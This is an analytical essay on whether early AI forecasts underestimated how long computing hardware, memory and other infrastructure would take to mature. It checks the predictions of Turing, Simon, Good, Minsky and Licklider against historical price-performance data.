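# Did early AI forecasts underestimate how long computing infrastructure would take to mature?

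## What is being asked, and what would answer it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a field of research in the 1950s, and several of its founders expected machines to have general human abilities within a few decades. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design their own successors would come in 1978. Most of the predicted dates passed without such machines. According to Muehlhauser (2016), most researchers had grown wary of these predictions by the mid-1970s. He traced the best-known ones to their sources and found that later retellings often exaggerate them. Even so, the best-known early forecasts (here, published predictions of human-level or near-human machine intelligence from 1950 to about 1973) were far too early, and there are two competing explanations for this.

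One possible explanation is hardware. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), an essay he wrote as a student at Stanford, Moravec estimated that the computers of the time fell short of animal nervous systems by a factor of about a million, and he gave that gap as a reason for the field's disappointing progress. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, blamed missing ideas instead. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and thought that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. Moravec's view implies that the founders failed to ask how long cheap computing would take, while McCarthy's implies that they could have missed their dates even with unlimited computing power.

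*Complementary infrastructure* is everything an AI method needs besides the method itself: processors, memory, storage, data, networks and a way for researchers to access them. These inputs are complementary in the economic sense that more of one is worth little without more of another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about present-day AI research, where a shortage of one input limits output only to the extent that the inputs are complements.

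*Physical delay* is time lost because the machines or data that a known method needed did not exist or cost too much. *Conceptual delay* is time lost because nobody yet knew a method that would work, no matter what machine ran it. Some delays fall between the two, when someone has a method on paper but nobody can tell that it is good because no machine can run it at the size where it starts to work. Calling this a shortage of ideas or of machines is partly a choice of words, but the verdict on the early forecasts depends a good deal on how common such delays were.

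### Units and two rules of thumb

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of FLOP a machine does each second, measures its speed. *Compute* is the amount of calculation a program uses or a machine can supply, and *training compute* is the total FLOP used to fit a learning system to its data. The same amount of training compute may take a day on a fast machine and a century on a slow one.

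Older sources give speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction may add two numbers, fetch one from memory or jump to another part of the program, so one MIPS is only roughly equivalent to a million FLOP/s. This approximation hardly matters when the gap between two speeds is a millionfold.

Memory holds what a program is working on, while storage, on disk or tape, keeps data that is not in use. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) estimates that memory has tended to grow in step with speed, at about one byte (one character of text) for each operation per second. At that ratio, a 1 MIPS machine (one million instructions per second) would have about a million bytes of memory.

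Two rules of thumb can be used to estimate the compute required by the neural networks behind today's language models from their size. Each network has N adjustable numbers, called parameters, and processes text in fragments called tokens.

- Producing one token takes about 2N operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition.
- Training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations.

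The factor is 6 because training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the rule in this form. The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to the others in the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, says this omitted part is usually under a tenth of the total. Researchers still use the rule, but it fits only networks in which every parameter is active for every token, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out.

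The largest model that Kaplan and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, and their full dataset had about 23 billion tokens. Training that model on one pass through the dataset would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine doing a million FLOP/s would need more than six million years for the training, and 50 minutes to produce a single token with the finished model. It also could not hold the parameters in memory. These figures apply to a method that eventually worked but that the early forecasters did not have in mind, and not to the hand-written reasoning programs of the 1960s.

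### Four errors about infrastructure

A forecaster can misjudge how much computing the task needs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled estimating the human brain's computing power at about a trillion operations a second in 1974, ten trillion in the 1980s and a hundred trillion in the 1990s. Bostrom's range was wider, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, depending mostly on how much of the brain's signalling is redundant.

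How fast computing will get cheaper is a separate guess. Using his upper figure, Bostrom expected supercomputers to be fast enough by about 2015 if speed doubled every twelve months, and by 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months.

Forecasts also need to account for who will be able to afford the machines. Moravec recalls that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS for some 35 years, until around 1990. Meanwhile, the price of that much computing power fell from about a million dollars in the 1970s to tens of thousands by the mid-1980s. Someone could have predicted the price correctly and still been badly wrong about how powerful researchers' computers would be.

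Finally, a forecaster can leave infrastructure out altogether. This is hard to detect, because a forecast that doesn't mention hardware may come from someone who forgot about it or from someone who judged the existing machines good enough. McCarthy was in the second group, so if he was wrong, his mistake was about how much computing the task needs.

A forecast can omit a factor without being less accurate as a result. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) estimated when computers might simulate a whole human brain. He deliberately ignored storage because he judged that enough of it would very likely exist many years before enough processing power. If he is right, the omission does not affect his estimate. The same could be true of the early AI forecasts. Suppose someone in 1960 ignored the price of computing and predicted human-level machines by 1980. If adequate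 machines had become affordable in 1978 but a workable method had appeared only in 2010, accounting for price would not have changed the forecast.

### How long is the wait for an affordable machine?

Suppose the task requires a machine of speed C, a unit of speed costs p today, and the researchers have a budget of B. The machine would cost C × p today. If *price-performance*, the speed that a fixed sum buys, doubles every d years, then after t years the machine costs C × p / 2^(t/d). The price comes down to the budget when

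t = d × log₂(C × p / B)

The logarithm counts how many doublings separate the budget from the price. (If the result is negative, the machine is already affordable.)

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the machines researchers can already afford are just fast enough, but has underestimated the computing power required by a factor of a million. A million is very nearly twenty doublings, so the mistake adds about 40 years to the wait if price-performance doubles every two years, and about 30 if it doubles every eighteen months. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) gives the first rate for the 1950s to 1970s and the second for the 1980s. The extra wait doesn't depend on the starting price or budget, provided the budget was no larger than the estimated cost at the outset. A tenfold underestimate adds under seven years at the slower rate and about five at the faster. A mistake about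 the doubling time, d, changes the whole wait in proportion.

The budget enters the formula through the same logarithm, and Moravec's 1974 plan shows how much it can matter. He put the gap at a millionfold and thought an Apollo-scale effort could close it in about ten years for a few billion dollars. His chart showed transistor costs falling a hundredfold per decade. Cheaper parts would supply a factor of 100, and nearly all the rest had to come from spending thousands of times more than the million dollars that a laboratory computer cost. Nobody funded such a project. At a constant budget of a million dollars, a hundredfold improvement per decade closes a millionfold gap in thirty years, by 2004. That year, by Moravec's account, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that performed over ten trillion operations a second and cost about six million dollars, or somewhat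 under two trillion operations a second per million dollars. Inflation aside, the formula works well here, but only for the hardware.

For a system that has to learn, C also depends on how long its builders will let the machine run, since it equals the training compute divided by that time. A longer run lowers C, but the benefit is limited because computers keep getting faster. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, calculates that if speed per dollar doubles every eighteen months, any job that would take more than about 26 months on today's machine will finish sooner if its owner waits and buys a faster one.

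### The latest-date model and where it fails

The simplest way to put ideas, hardware and data together is to let human-level AI arrive on the latest of their three dates:

T = max(T_ideas, T_hardware, T_data)

The waiting-time formula gives the hardware date. Sandberg's brain model has this structure, with hardware, brain scanning and neuroscience as the inputs. He generated 100,000 random scenarios, and hardware was the last input to arrive in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With an older dataset of computing prices and the same assumptions about brains, hardware came last in only 32% and neuroscience in 51%. Sandberg warns that the percentages depend heavily on the model and that many of the inputs are his own guesses.

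Under this model, the delay can't be divided neatly among its causes. Suppose, using invented dates, that the hardware was ready in 2000, the data in 2005 and the ideas in 2010. Free supercomputers in 1960 would not have shortened the delay, and the right idea in 1960 would have shortened it by only five years, because the data would still have been missing until 2005. The physical and conceptual delays overlap for decades, so it makes little sense to attribute those years to just one of them.

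The model also rules out substitution, and in practice more of one input can partly replace another. In a companion survey of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) notes that good algorithms can make up for weak hardware, and plentiful computation for crude algorithms. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. In the version that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI research, effective research effort is

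F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ sets their relative weight. As σ falls to zero, F shrinks to whichever of K and L is smaller, and the scarcest input decides everything, as in the latest-date model. Above 1, enough of either input can stand in for the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, and a value indistinguishable from zero when they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run. So the same data support opposite answers, and they come from a decade quite unlike the 1960s.

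The economist Robin Hanson had pressed Moravec on this point much earlier. In *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, Hanson (1998) asked why, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, one shouldn't dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a toy calculation in which the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations have fast enough machines in year 20, while ten researchers with ten-million-dollar machines have them in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error. Hanson answered that a proper model needed a production function, an equation giving the rate of successful trials for any mix of machines and researchers.

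Another weakness is that the dates of the ideas and the hardware are not independent. Moravec argued in 1976 that faster machines would let researchers compare by experiment schemes that were then impractical to run, and that the results would suggest better ones. If he was right, a delay that seems due to missing ideas may be due to slow hardware.

The value of an idea can also depend on the available hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the LSTM, a neural network design from the 1990s, with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one, so a researcher with a small machine would have had less reason to switch.

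### Evidence that could separate the explanations

McCarthy argued in his reply to Moravec that if a method lacks only speed, a slow run should already show that it works. On Moravec's estimates, fully processing a million-pixel image would take about 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, and McCarthy remarked that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer machine would need nine hours. A brute-force solution to vision should therefore be demonstrable, but McCarthy did not believe that one existed. This test works for a finished program that fits in memory, but not for one that must first learn for six million years.

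Researchers can also rerun old methods on new machines, and new methods at the scale of old machines. If a program from 1965 still performs poorly with a million times more compute, it lacked something other than speed. If a modern method does useful work when shrunk to the computing a 1965 laboratory could afford, the laboratory lacked the idea. Gundlach and colleagues did something similar for recent designs, retraining older networks at several scales. Such experiments somewhat overstate what earlier laboratories could have done, because today's experimenters know which settings work, and finding them the first time took compute as well.

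Comparing fields is more likely to mislead. Moravec pointed to chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, where performance had kept pace with computer speed. Hanson objected that many AI researchers had long avoided those problems because they seemed limited by processing power, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by knowledge instead. Moravec's examples are therefore weak evidence about whether performance tracks computer speed on the problems those researchers chose.

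The price of the machine when a method first succeeds is perhaps more telling. In Sandberg's scenarios, when hardware comes last, simulations of smaller animal brains give years of warning, and the first human one is barely affordable. When neuroscience comes last, success can be sudden and the hardware very cheap, in some scenarios cheap enough to run billions of copies for a million dollars. The equivalent question for AI's history is what machines the successful methods first worked on, and how long such machines had been affordable. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) lists machine learning around 2012 among the things that became feasible when an exponential improvement in computing crossed a threshold. That timing supports the hardware explanation only if a workable method already existed and had been failing on older machines.

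## What did the forecasters of 1950 to 1973 say about the machines they would need?

The first of the well-known forecasts also discusses hardware the most. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. This is a much lower standard than general human ability.

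Turing based his estimate of the storage required on the brain. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, or bits, and he favoured the low end. He also thought that most of this capacity holds visual impressions and that the higher kinds of thinking use very little of it. He therefore said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind man. He put the 11th edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that. The Manchester computer he used stored about 165,000 bits, but he considered 10⁷ quite practicable with existing techniques.

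He worried less about speed. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he thought this margin of safety could make up for speed lost elsewhere. He expected that the machines would probably not have to get any faster.

The program still had to be written, and Turing called the whole problem "mainly one of programming". He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. Working every day, they would write about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, just enough to fill the storage he had estimated. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then teaching it. He assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as a human child's education, but he did not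 estimate how much calculation the learning would take.

### Checking Turing's storage and speed

A store of 10⁹ bits is 125 million bytes, about 6,000 times what the Manchester machine had. That is between twelve and thirteen doublings, so storage had to double only about once every four years to meet Turing's forecast. It grew faster than that, and the storage he forecast was cheap by his deadline. Personal computers commonly had hard disks of this size by the early 1990s and this much memory by around 2000.

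It is harder to say whether 10⁹ bits is enough for the game. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a five-minute version in which interrogators took some models for the human at least as often as they chose the real person. One of those models had 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it fills about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or 6,500 times Turing's estimate. Rounding each parameter to four bits lowers the ratio to about 1,600 but loses some accuracy. Jones and Bergen were not looking for the smallest program that would work, so their result gives only an upper limit on the storage the game requires.

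His claim about speed looks much worse. Suppose a machine of 1950 did a thousand operations a second, a generous figure for the one at Manchester, and had to run a language model with a billion parameters, which is small by present standards. At two operations per parameter, one token would take two million seconds, or 23 days. An English word is usually a little more than one token, so the machine would produce roughly one word a month. A machine a hundred times faster would still need more than five hours per token. Even the 250-million-parameter model that just fits into Turing's store would take nearly six days per token at the slower speed.

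The same calculation can also start from the machine's speed and give the largest model it could run. In Turing's sample conversation, the witness takes about 30 seconds over an addition. A machine doing a thousand operations a second gets through 30,000 in that time, so a model giving a ten-token reply could have at most 1,500 parameters. By the 6ND rule, training the 250-million-parameter model on a billion tokens would take the same machine about 48 million years.

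Turing was wrong to compare the speed of the parts, because some 10¹⁰ nerve cells work in the cortex at the same time, while a computer of his day carried out one instruction after another. Even if reproducing each cell's action took only one instruction, a computer that ran a thousand times as fast as a cell would be too slow by a factor of ten million. If the game needs only a tenth of the brain, the proportion suggested by Turing's 10⁹ bits and the lowest estimate of the brain's capacity, the shortfall is still a factor of a million. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described the same difference between brains and computers in a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes.

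This calculation applies only to a language model of this type, which uses every parameter for every token. The kind of program the sixty programmers would have written could look up only what each question required, leaving most of its 10⁹ bits idle, and might have replied quickly enough even in 1950. It is unclear whether any such program could play the game well, since the clearest successes so far have come from very large neural networks.

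### Simon and Newell

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two other founders of the field, expected results much sooner. In a talk that Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
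- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

Beyond that, "in a visible future", machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They gave no date for this.

The blog Conversable Economist reprints long passages from the talk, which mention hardware as a requirement only once. The two men claimed that intuition, insight and learning were no longer exclusively human, because people could program "any large high-speed computer" to show them. They therefore considered the large computers of 1957 good enough. They based their ten-year forecast on existing programs and the pace of research. They pointed to a program of their own that found proofs of theorems, another that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and one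 that played a fair game of checkers, but warned that such examples were still very few.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print to Simon and Newell's predictions. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized his complaint: the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, on a vastly faster machine. Langlois (2002) reports in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon maintained in a 1994 interview that all his predictions had come true except the chess prediction, which was off by only a factor of four.

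Simon's most quoted forecast comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, which he reprinted in 1965. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser gives this as an example of how people exaggerate early hype by quoting it without context. Simon went on to say that people would keep their comparative advantage in many jobs, including some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level machines.

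The context seems to me to support the usual reading more than Muehlhauser allows.

Comparative advantage concerns who does which jobs when machines can do all of them. In an example from Simon that Langlois quotes, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic and a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. The share of bookkeepers then falls and the share of stenographers rises, although the machines are better at both jobs. In the same essay, Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organisation. He thought he would be surprised if duplicating the brain's problem-solving abilities took more than another decade, but he expected eyes, hands and legs to take much longer.

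The passages that Langlois quotes attribute all this to people having learned to write complex information-processing programs. In these passages, relative costs affect how employers would use the machines, but not the date by which the machines would be capable.

### Good's price for an artificial brain

In a 1959 report that Muehlhauser quotes, I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that such a brain would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He suggested that a machine costing perhaps $100 million could then start designing a better one.

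Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good gave the date as 1978 and the cost as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. He said he had set the cost so high because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. His central figure works out to five cents per neuron, or a twentieth of a cent per dendrite.

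He added that he might have overestimated, since the electronic components of the future would work about a million times as fast as a neuron. Presumably he meant that one fast component could replace many slow cells by doing their work in turn, though he did not say how many. If one component could replace a million neurons, ten thousand components would cover the whole cortex. The machine would still need just as much memory, because it would have to store the state of every connection.

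Good believed that better programming techniques were speeding up the work more than better computers were. But he thought programming might not be enough, and that builders might need random-looking networks with many parts working in parallel, as in the brain. He saw the main problem as matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Once someone had the right design for that, the rest would be largely a matter of money, with a machine of a baby's intelligence costing many times more and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that.

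One of his notes records a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural networks might be very misleading when the number of components was too small. In 1963 Shannon said the largest simulated networks had a few thousand cells, compared with ten billion in the brain. If Fairthorne was right, tests on networks this small could have led researchers to reject a workable idea.

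In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that within the twentieth century someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. By 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the central date he gave in 1962.

### Minsky, and a quotation to leave out

Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave looser dates. In 1961, when he was 33, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." (He died in 2016.) In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

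Minsky's clearest statement about hardware comes from the 1961 panel discussion in which Shannon took part. He thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a computer from 1954, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. He was more willing to bet that, with the right program, it could read printed letters faster than a human. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, replied that these were nice bets and asked how long everyone would have to wait. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 smartphone does about 2.9 million times as many arithmetic operations per second as the 704.

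At the panel, Shannon himself said that theory was the harder part. He suspected that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple function of its own. He expected the hardware to be ready if someone solved that theoretical problem in the next few years, because laboratories were already working on much smaller components and would almost certainly have them within a decade.

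Minsky probably never made the most dramatic forecast attributed to him. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The histories that Muehlhauser consulted report that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky called the quotation made up.

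There are other reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. He also said Darrach described seeing Shakey hurry from office to office, even though nobody had demonstrated the robot to him because the laboratory was changing computers. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could travel about the moon for months, although by one historian's account it could barely manage a straight corridor.

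Minsky had an obvious motive for denying the quotation, and Muehlhauser had found no copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine was between four and four hundred years away, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it dates from 1981. Minsky may therefore have said something like what Darrach printed, but the article is too unreliable to use as evidence for what he expected or for the "15 years" it attributes to his colleagues.

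### Licklider's list of missing equipment

The most detailed account of missing infrastructure appears in Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), although its main forecast was about a partnership between people and computers. Licklider wanted them to think through problems together, with the person setting goals and the computer doing the clerical work. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but cited an Air Force study group that did not expect them to be able to do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

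Licklider then listed what was missing. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to serve one person, so many users would have to share it. At the time, someone might formulate a problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and wait until the following week for the computer to spend 47 seconds calculating the answer. He imagined "thinking centers" in ten or fifteen years, with communication lines connecting them to one another and to their users, who would split the cost of the huge memories.

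Memory was the expensive part. Licklider wrote that storing any appreciable fraction of the technical literature would take "billions of bits and, unless things change markedly, billions of dollars", or about a dollar a bit if taken literally. At this price, Turing's store of 10⁹ bits would have cost a billion dollars, twice Good's central estimate for an entire artificial brain. Storing one bit for each of the 10¹² dendrites in Good's calculation would have cost a trillion dollars. Licklider's figure is only an order of magnitude, and he expected cheaper kinds of memory that a computer could read but not erase. Still, the comparison suggests that Good either left most of the cost of memory out of his estimate or assumed that memory would soon be far cheaper.

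The list also included other things that computers needed: ways to find information by name or by pattern without searching through everything, languages in which a person could state a goal instead of every step, and better input and output. Most computers offered nothing more immediate than an electric typewriter, and Licklider knew of nothing as convenient as a pencil and pad.

He noticed that these shortages could make one another worse. For example, one promising approach was to let people combine ready-made pieces of program as they combine words in speech, but few people were working on it, apparently because the result would be of little value on existing computers.

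Speech recognition showed the opposite effect. Two or three years before 1960, specialists had thought that recognising a sizeable vocabulary would take ten or fifteen years, because it first required more knowledge of acoustics and language. By 1960, some thought that computers could speed up the search for that knowledge, or that clever programs could manage without much of it. Licklider reported that several organisations would happily try to build a 2,000-word recogniser within five years, provided that people spoke clearly and without unusual accents.

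### How widespread was the optimism?

The famous forecasts come from only a few people. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but he found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't say how soon to expect human-level machines. In a collection of published forecasts he categorized, only five came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. Those who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, so the published predictions could easily make the field look more optimistic than it was.

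The one survey from the period supports this. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near the field, when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly, the median was a little over 40 years, about twice as long as Simon had allowed in 1960. But optimism was already fading by 1972, and the survey doesn't show what the same people would have answered ten years earlier. The respondents also don't seem to have said how confident they were.

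### Who left infrastructure out?

| Forecaster | Target | Date | What they said about machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | 10⁹ bits of storage, probably no extra speed, and sixty programmers for fifty years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | World chess champion, and three other goals | 1967 | Any large high-speed computer will do |
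| Simon, 1960 | Any work a person can do | 1980 | Programs provide the ability, and relative costs decide how employers use it |
| Good, 1959 to 1970 | A machine that can design its successors, later an "ultraintelligent" one | About 1979, then 1978, then by 2000, then 1994 ± 10 | $100 million in 1959, and $50 million to $5 billion in 1962 |
| Minsky, 1961 and 1967 | Machines that surpass people, and AI substantially solved | Within a lifetime, and within a generation | An IBM 704 with more memory might be enough in fairly broad areas |
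| Licklider, 1960 | People and computers thinking together | "Thinking centers" by 1970 to 1975 | Shared computers, cheaper memory, new languages and better displays |
| Michie's survey, 1972 | Adult human level | 27% by 1992, 32% from 1992 to 2022, 42% later | Respondents gave dates only |

It is hard to argue that any of these forecasters simply forgot about infrastructure. Simon and Newell come closest, because their ten-year predictions don't seem to depend on better machines, but they had said that the existing ones would do. Turing and Minsky considered what machines would be needed and set the requirement too low, Turing for speed and Minsky, more tentatively, for everything except memory. Good and Licklider put prices on what they wanted. In the passages quoted here, no one works out a date from how fast computing was getting cheaper. The three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 in the collection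 that Muehlhauser examined, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all use that method.

The effect of underestimating the computing speed needed depends on the forecast's deadline. A billion-parameter model needs two billion operations a second to produce one token a second. If price-performance doubled every two years and the budget stayed at the price of a 1950 computer, going from a thousand operations a second to that speed would take 21 doublings, or 42 years, and finish in 1992. The same calculation for the 405-billion-parameter model gives 2009. Turing's fifty-year deadline therefore allowed enough time to make up for most of his underestimate of the speed needed to run such a model, though training either one would have taken far more computing.

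A ten-year forecast leaves much less room for error. At the same rate of improvement, Simon and Newell could expect machines only 32 times better for the money by 1967, so they had to be nearly right about the computing required. Good's forecast ran sixteen years from 1962, long enough for a 256-fold improvement. His $500 million budget, if someone had provided it, would have bought about 500 laboratory computers at $1 million each, bringing the total increase in computing power to roughly 128,000-fold.

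## How fast did computing become cheaper, and how much of it went into AI?

A doubling every two years is only a rough average, and the pace varied considerably between decades. The economist William Nordhaus (2007) measured the pace in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, using data on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the computers of 2006.

### The price of a calculation

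Nordhaus set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at one unit. On that scale, the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer that engineers treat as the standard 1 MIPS machine, scores about 150 million. No single test works for the whole period, so he linked several. He used addition times for the early calculators, a formula combining memory, word length and calculation time for computers up to about 1975, and sets of test programs after that. Errors could build up across the linked tests, so a colleague timed a modern PC on plain additions and multiplications, and the result was within about 15% of the figure from the linked tests. For prices, Nordhaus added up interest, depreciation and running costs and adjusted for inflation.

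His yearly rates work out to these figures for price-performance:

| Period | Doubling time | Gain over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 90-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 70-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 800-fold |

*Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) plots how much speed $1,000 bought for 150 machines since 1900. It shows a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, or a doubling every two years. For 1960 to 1990, the years that matter most here, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) puts the gain at 100,000-fold, and Nordhaus's rates compound to about 110,000-fold. The two estimates are not independent, since Nordhaus borrowed a formula and some estimates from Moravec.

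Moravec and Nordhaus disagree about the years around 1980. Moravec thought progress sped up in the 1980s, to a doubling every eighteen months, while Nordhaus found that it first slowed markedly. But the slowdown is just short of statistically significant by the usual test, and Nordhaus could not establish when it happened or what caused it.

The pace also depended on what size of machine a customer wanted. Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation collected speeds and rents for computers introduced between 1944 and 1967, and a blog post, Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), refits his data. Between 1953 and 1961 a dollar bought about 15% more seconds each year on a computer of a given speed, so the rent for that speed halved only every five years. Faster machines were much better value, however. A rule of the time called Grosch's law held that speed rises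 as the square of the cost, and for commercial work the refitted exponent is even higher, about 2.4. Together these figures imply that a customer who kept paying the same rent could get about 40% more speed each year, a doubling in just over two years. (For scientific work the exponent is in doubt: Knight got 1.9 and the blog's author 3.6 from what should be the same data.)

Moravec's paper and his book chapter, Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, give round figures for the machines that AI laboratories typically used:

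| Machine | Period | Price | Speed | MIPS per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 | 1970s | $1,000,000 | Just under 1 MIPS | 0.001 |
| VAX | Early 1980s | $100,000 | 1 MIPS | 0.01 |
| Sun-3 workstation | Mid to late 1980s | $10,000 | 1 MIPS | 0.1 |
| Low-end personal computer | 1990 | $1,000 | 1 MIPS | 1 |
| Personal computer | 1997 | A few thousand dollars | Over 100 MIPS | About 30 |

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the performance an average dollar bought in specialised AI chips grew by 49% a year after inflation between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3). It hardly changed until mid-2024, then rose quickly as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. The rate is about the same over a longer period, as Nvidia's recent GB300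 offers roughly 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. AI hardware is therefore getting cheaper about as fast as computers did in the 1950s and 1960s, but a good deal more slowly than they did between 1985 and 2006.

None of these series covers the rest of the infrastructure. Nordhaus says he left out the costs and benefits of software, programming languages, input and output devices, and data transmission. A researcher in 1970 who could afford the processor might still have had to wait for these.

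### What did people expect of hardware?

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year since the invention of the integrated circuit. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, taking chips from about 64 components to about 65,000 by 1975. But chips had only around ten thousand components by the mid-1970s, according to Moravec, and by then Moore had predicted slower growth. Nordhaus gives the new rate as a doubling every eighteen months, but Moore's 1975 paper gives about two years.

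Chips are only part of a computer, and whole computers improved even more slowly than chips. If the price of computing had fallen as fast as Moore expected the number of components on a chip to grow, computing would have been a thousand times cheaper by 1975. According to Nordhaus's figures, it was only 38 times cheaper by then and did not become a thousand times cheaper until about 1986. As a forecast of the price of computing, Moore's article would have been about eleven years too early.

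In 1976, Moravec assumed that transistors would become a hundred times cheaper each decade. Computing became only nine times cheaper between 1975 and 1985, but it then improved so quickly that it caught up with his projection by about 1994. Shannon was right to expect much smaller components within ten years of the 1961 panel, since the first microprocessor, which put a whole processor on one chip, appeared in 1971. Many engineers were too pessimistic. Moravec recalls a spate of articles in the mid-1970s, and another in 1996, warning that chips were close to their physical limits.

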